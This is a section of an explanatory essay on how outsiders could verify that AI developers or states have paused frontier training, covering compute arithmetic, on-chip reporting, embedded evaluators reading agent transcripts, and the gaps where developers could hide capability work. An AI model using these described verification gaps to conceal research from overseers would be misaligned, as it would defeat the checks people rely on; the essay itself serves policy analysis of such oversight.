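
### What outsiders could verify

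A developer is more likely to stop if it can confirm that its rivals have stopped too. Public announcements are not enough to confirm this, because they can come late. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so a rival relying on its announcements would have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

Large pretraining runs are the easiest to check because they need so many chips. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips and almost eight years on 1,000. A developer would struggle to hide a site with 100,000 chips, which draws more power than many towns. But outsiders can't tell from the site's power use whether it is training a model or serving customers. They would need job logs, or equipment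 on the chips that reports what kind of work the chips are doing.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary service, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, as it would for customers. A ban on internal use for AI research would be even harder to verify, because the same agent, on the same chips, could repair a billing system in the morning and a training pipeline in the afternoon. Only someone who can read the agents' transcripts could tell the difference, which in practice means an embedded evaluator. If one organisation had evaluators at several developers, it could confirm to each that the others had stopped, without revealing their methods.

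No inspector could verify a halt on all capability research, because staff can think of a better training method at home, test it in a small experiment and save it for the restart. An agreement would have to allow for this, and could limit the advantage it gives by requiring a new safety case before anyone used a method developed during the halt in a large run.

Verification between states is even harder, because neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors access to its best models. Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to speed up work on technology for checking agreements between parties that distrust each other. Until that technology exists, states could most plausibly agree to limit large training runs, since each can count at least some of the other's data centres and chips. But neither would know whether the other was still using its existing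 models to develop their successors.
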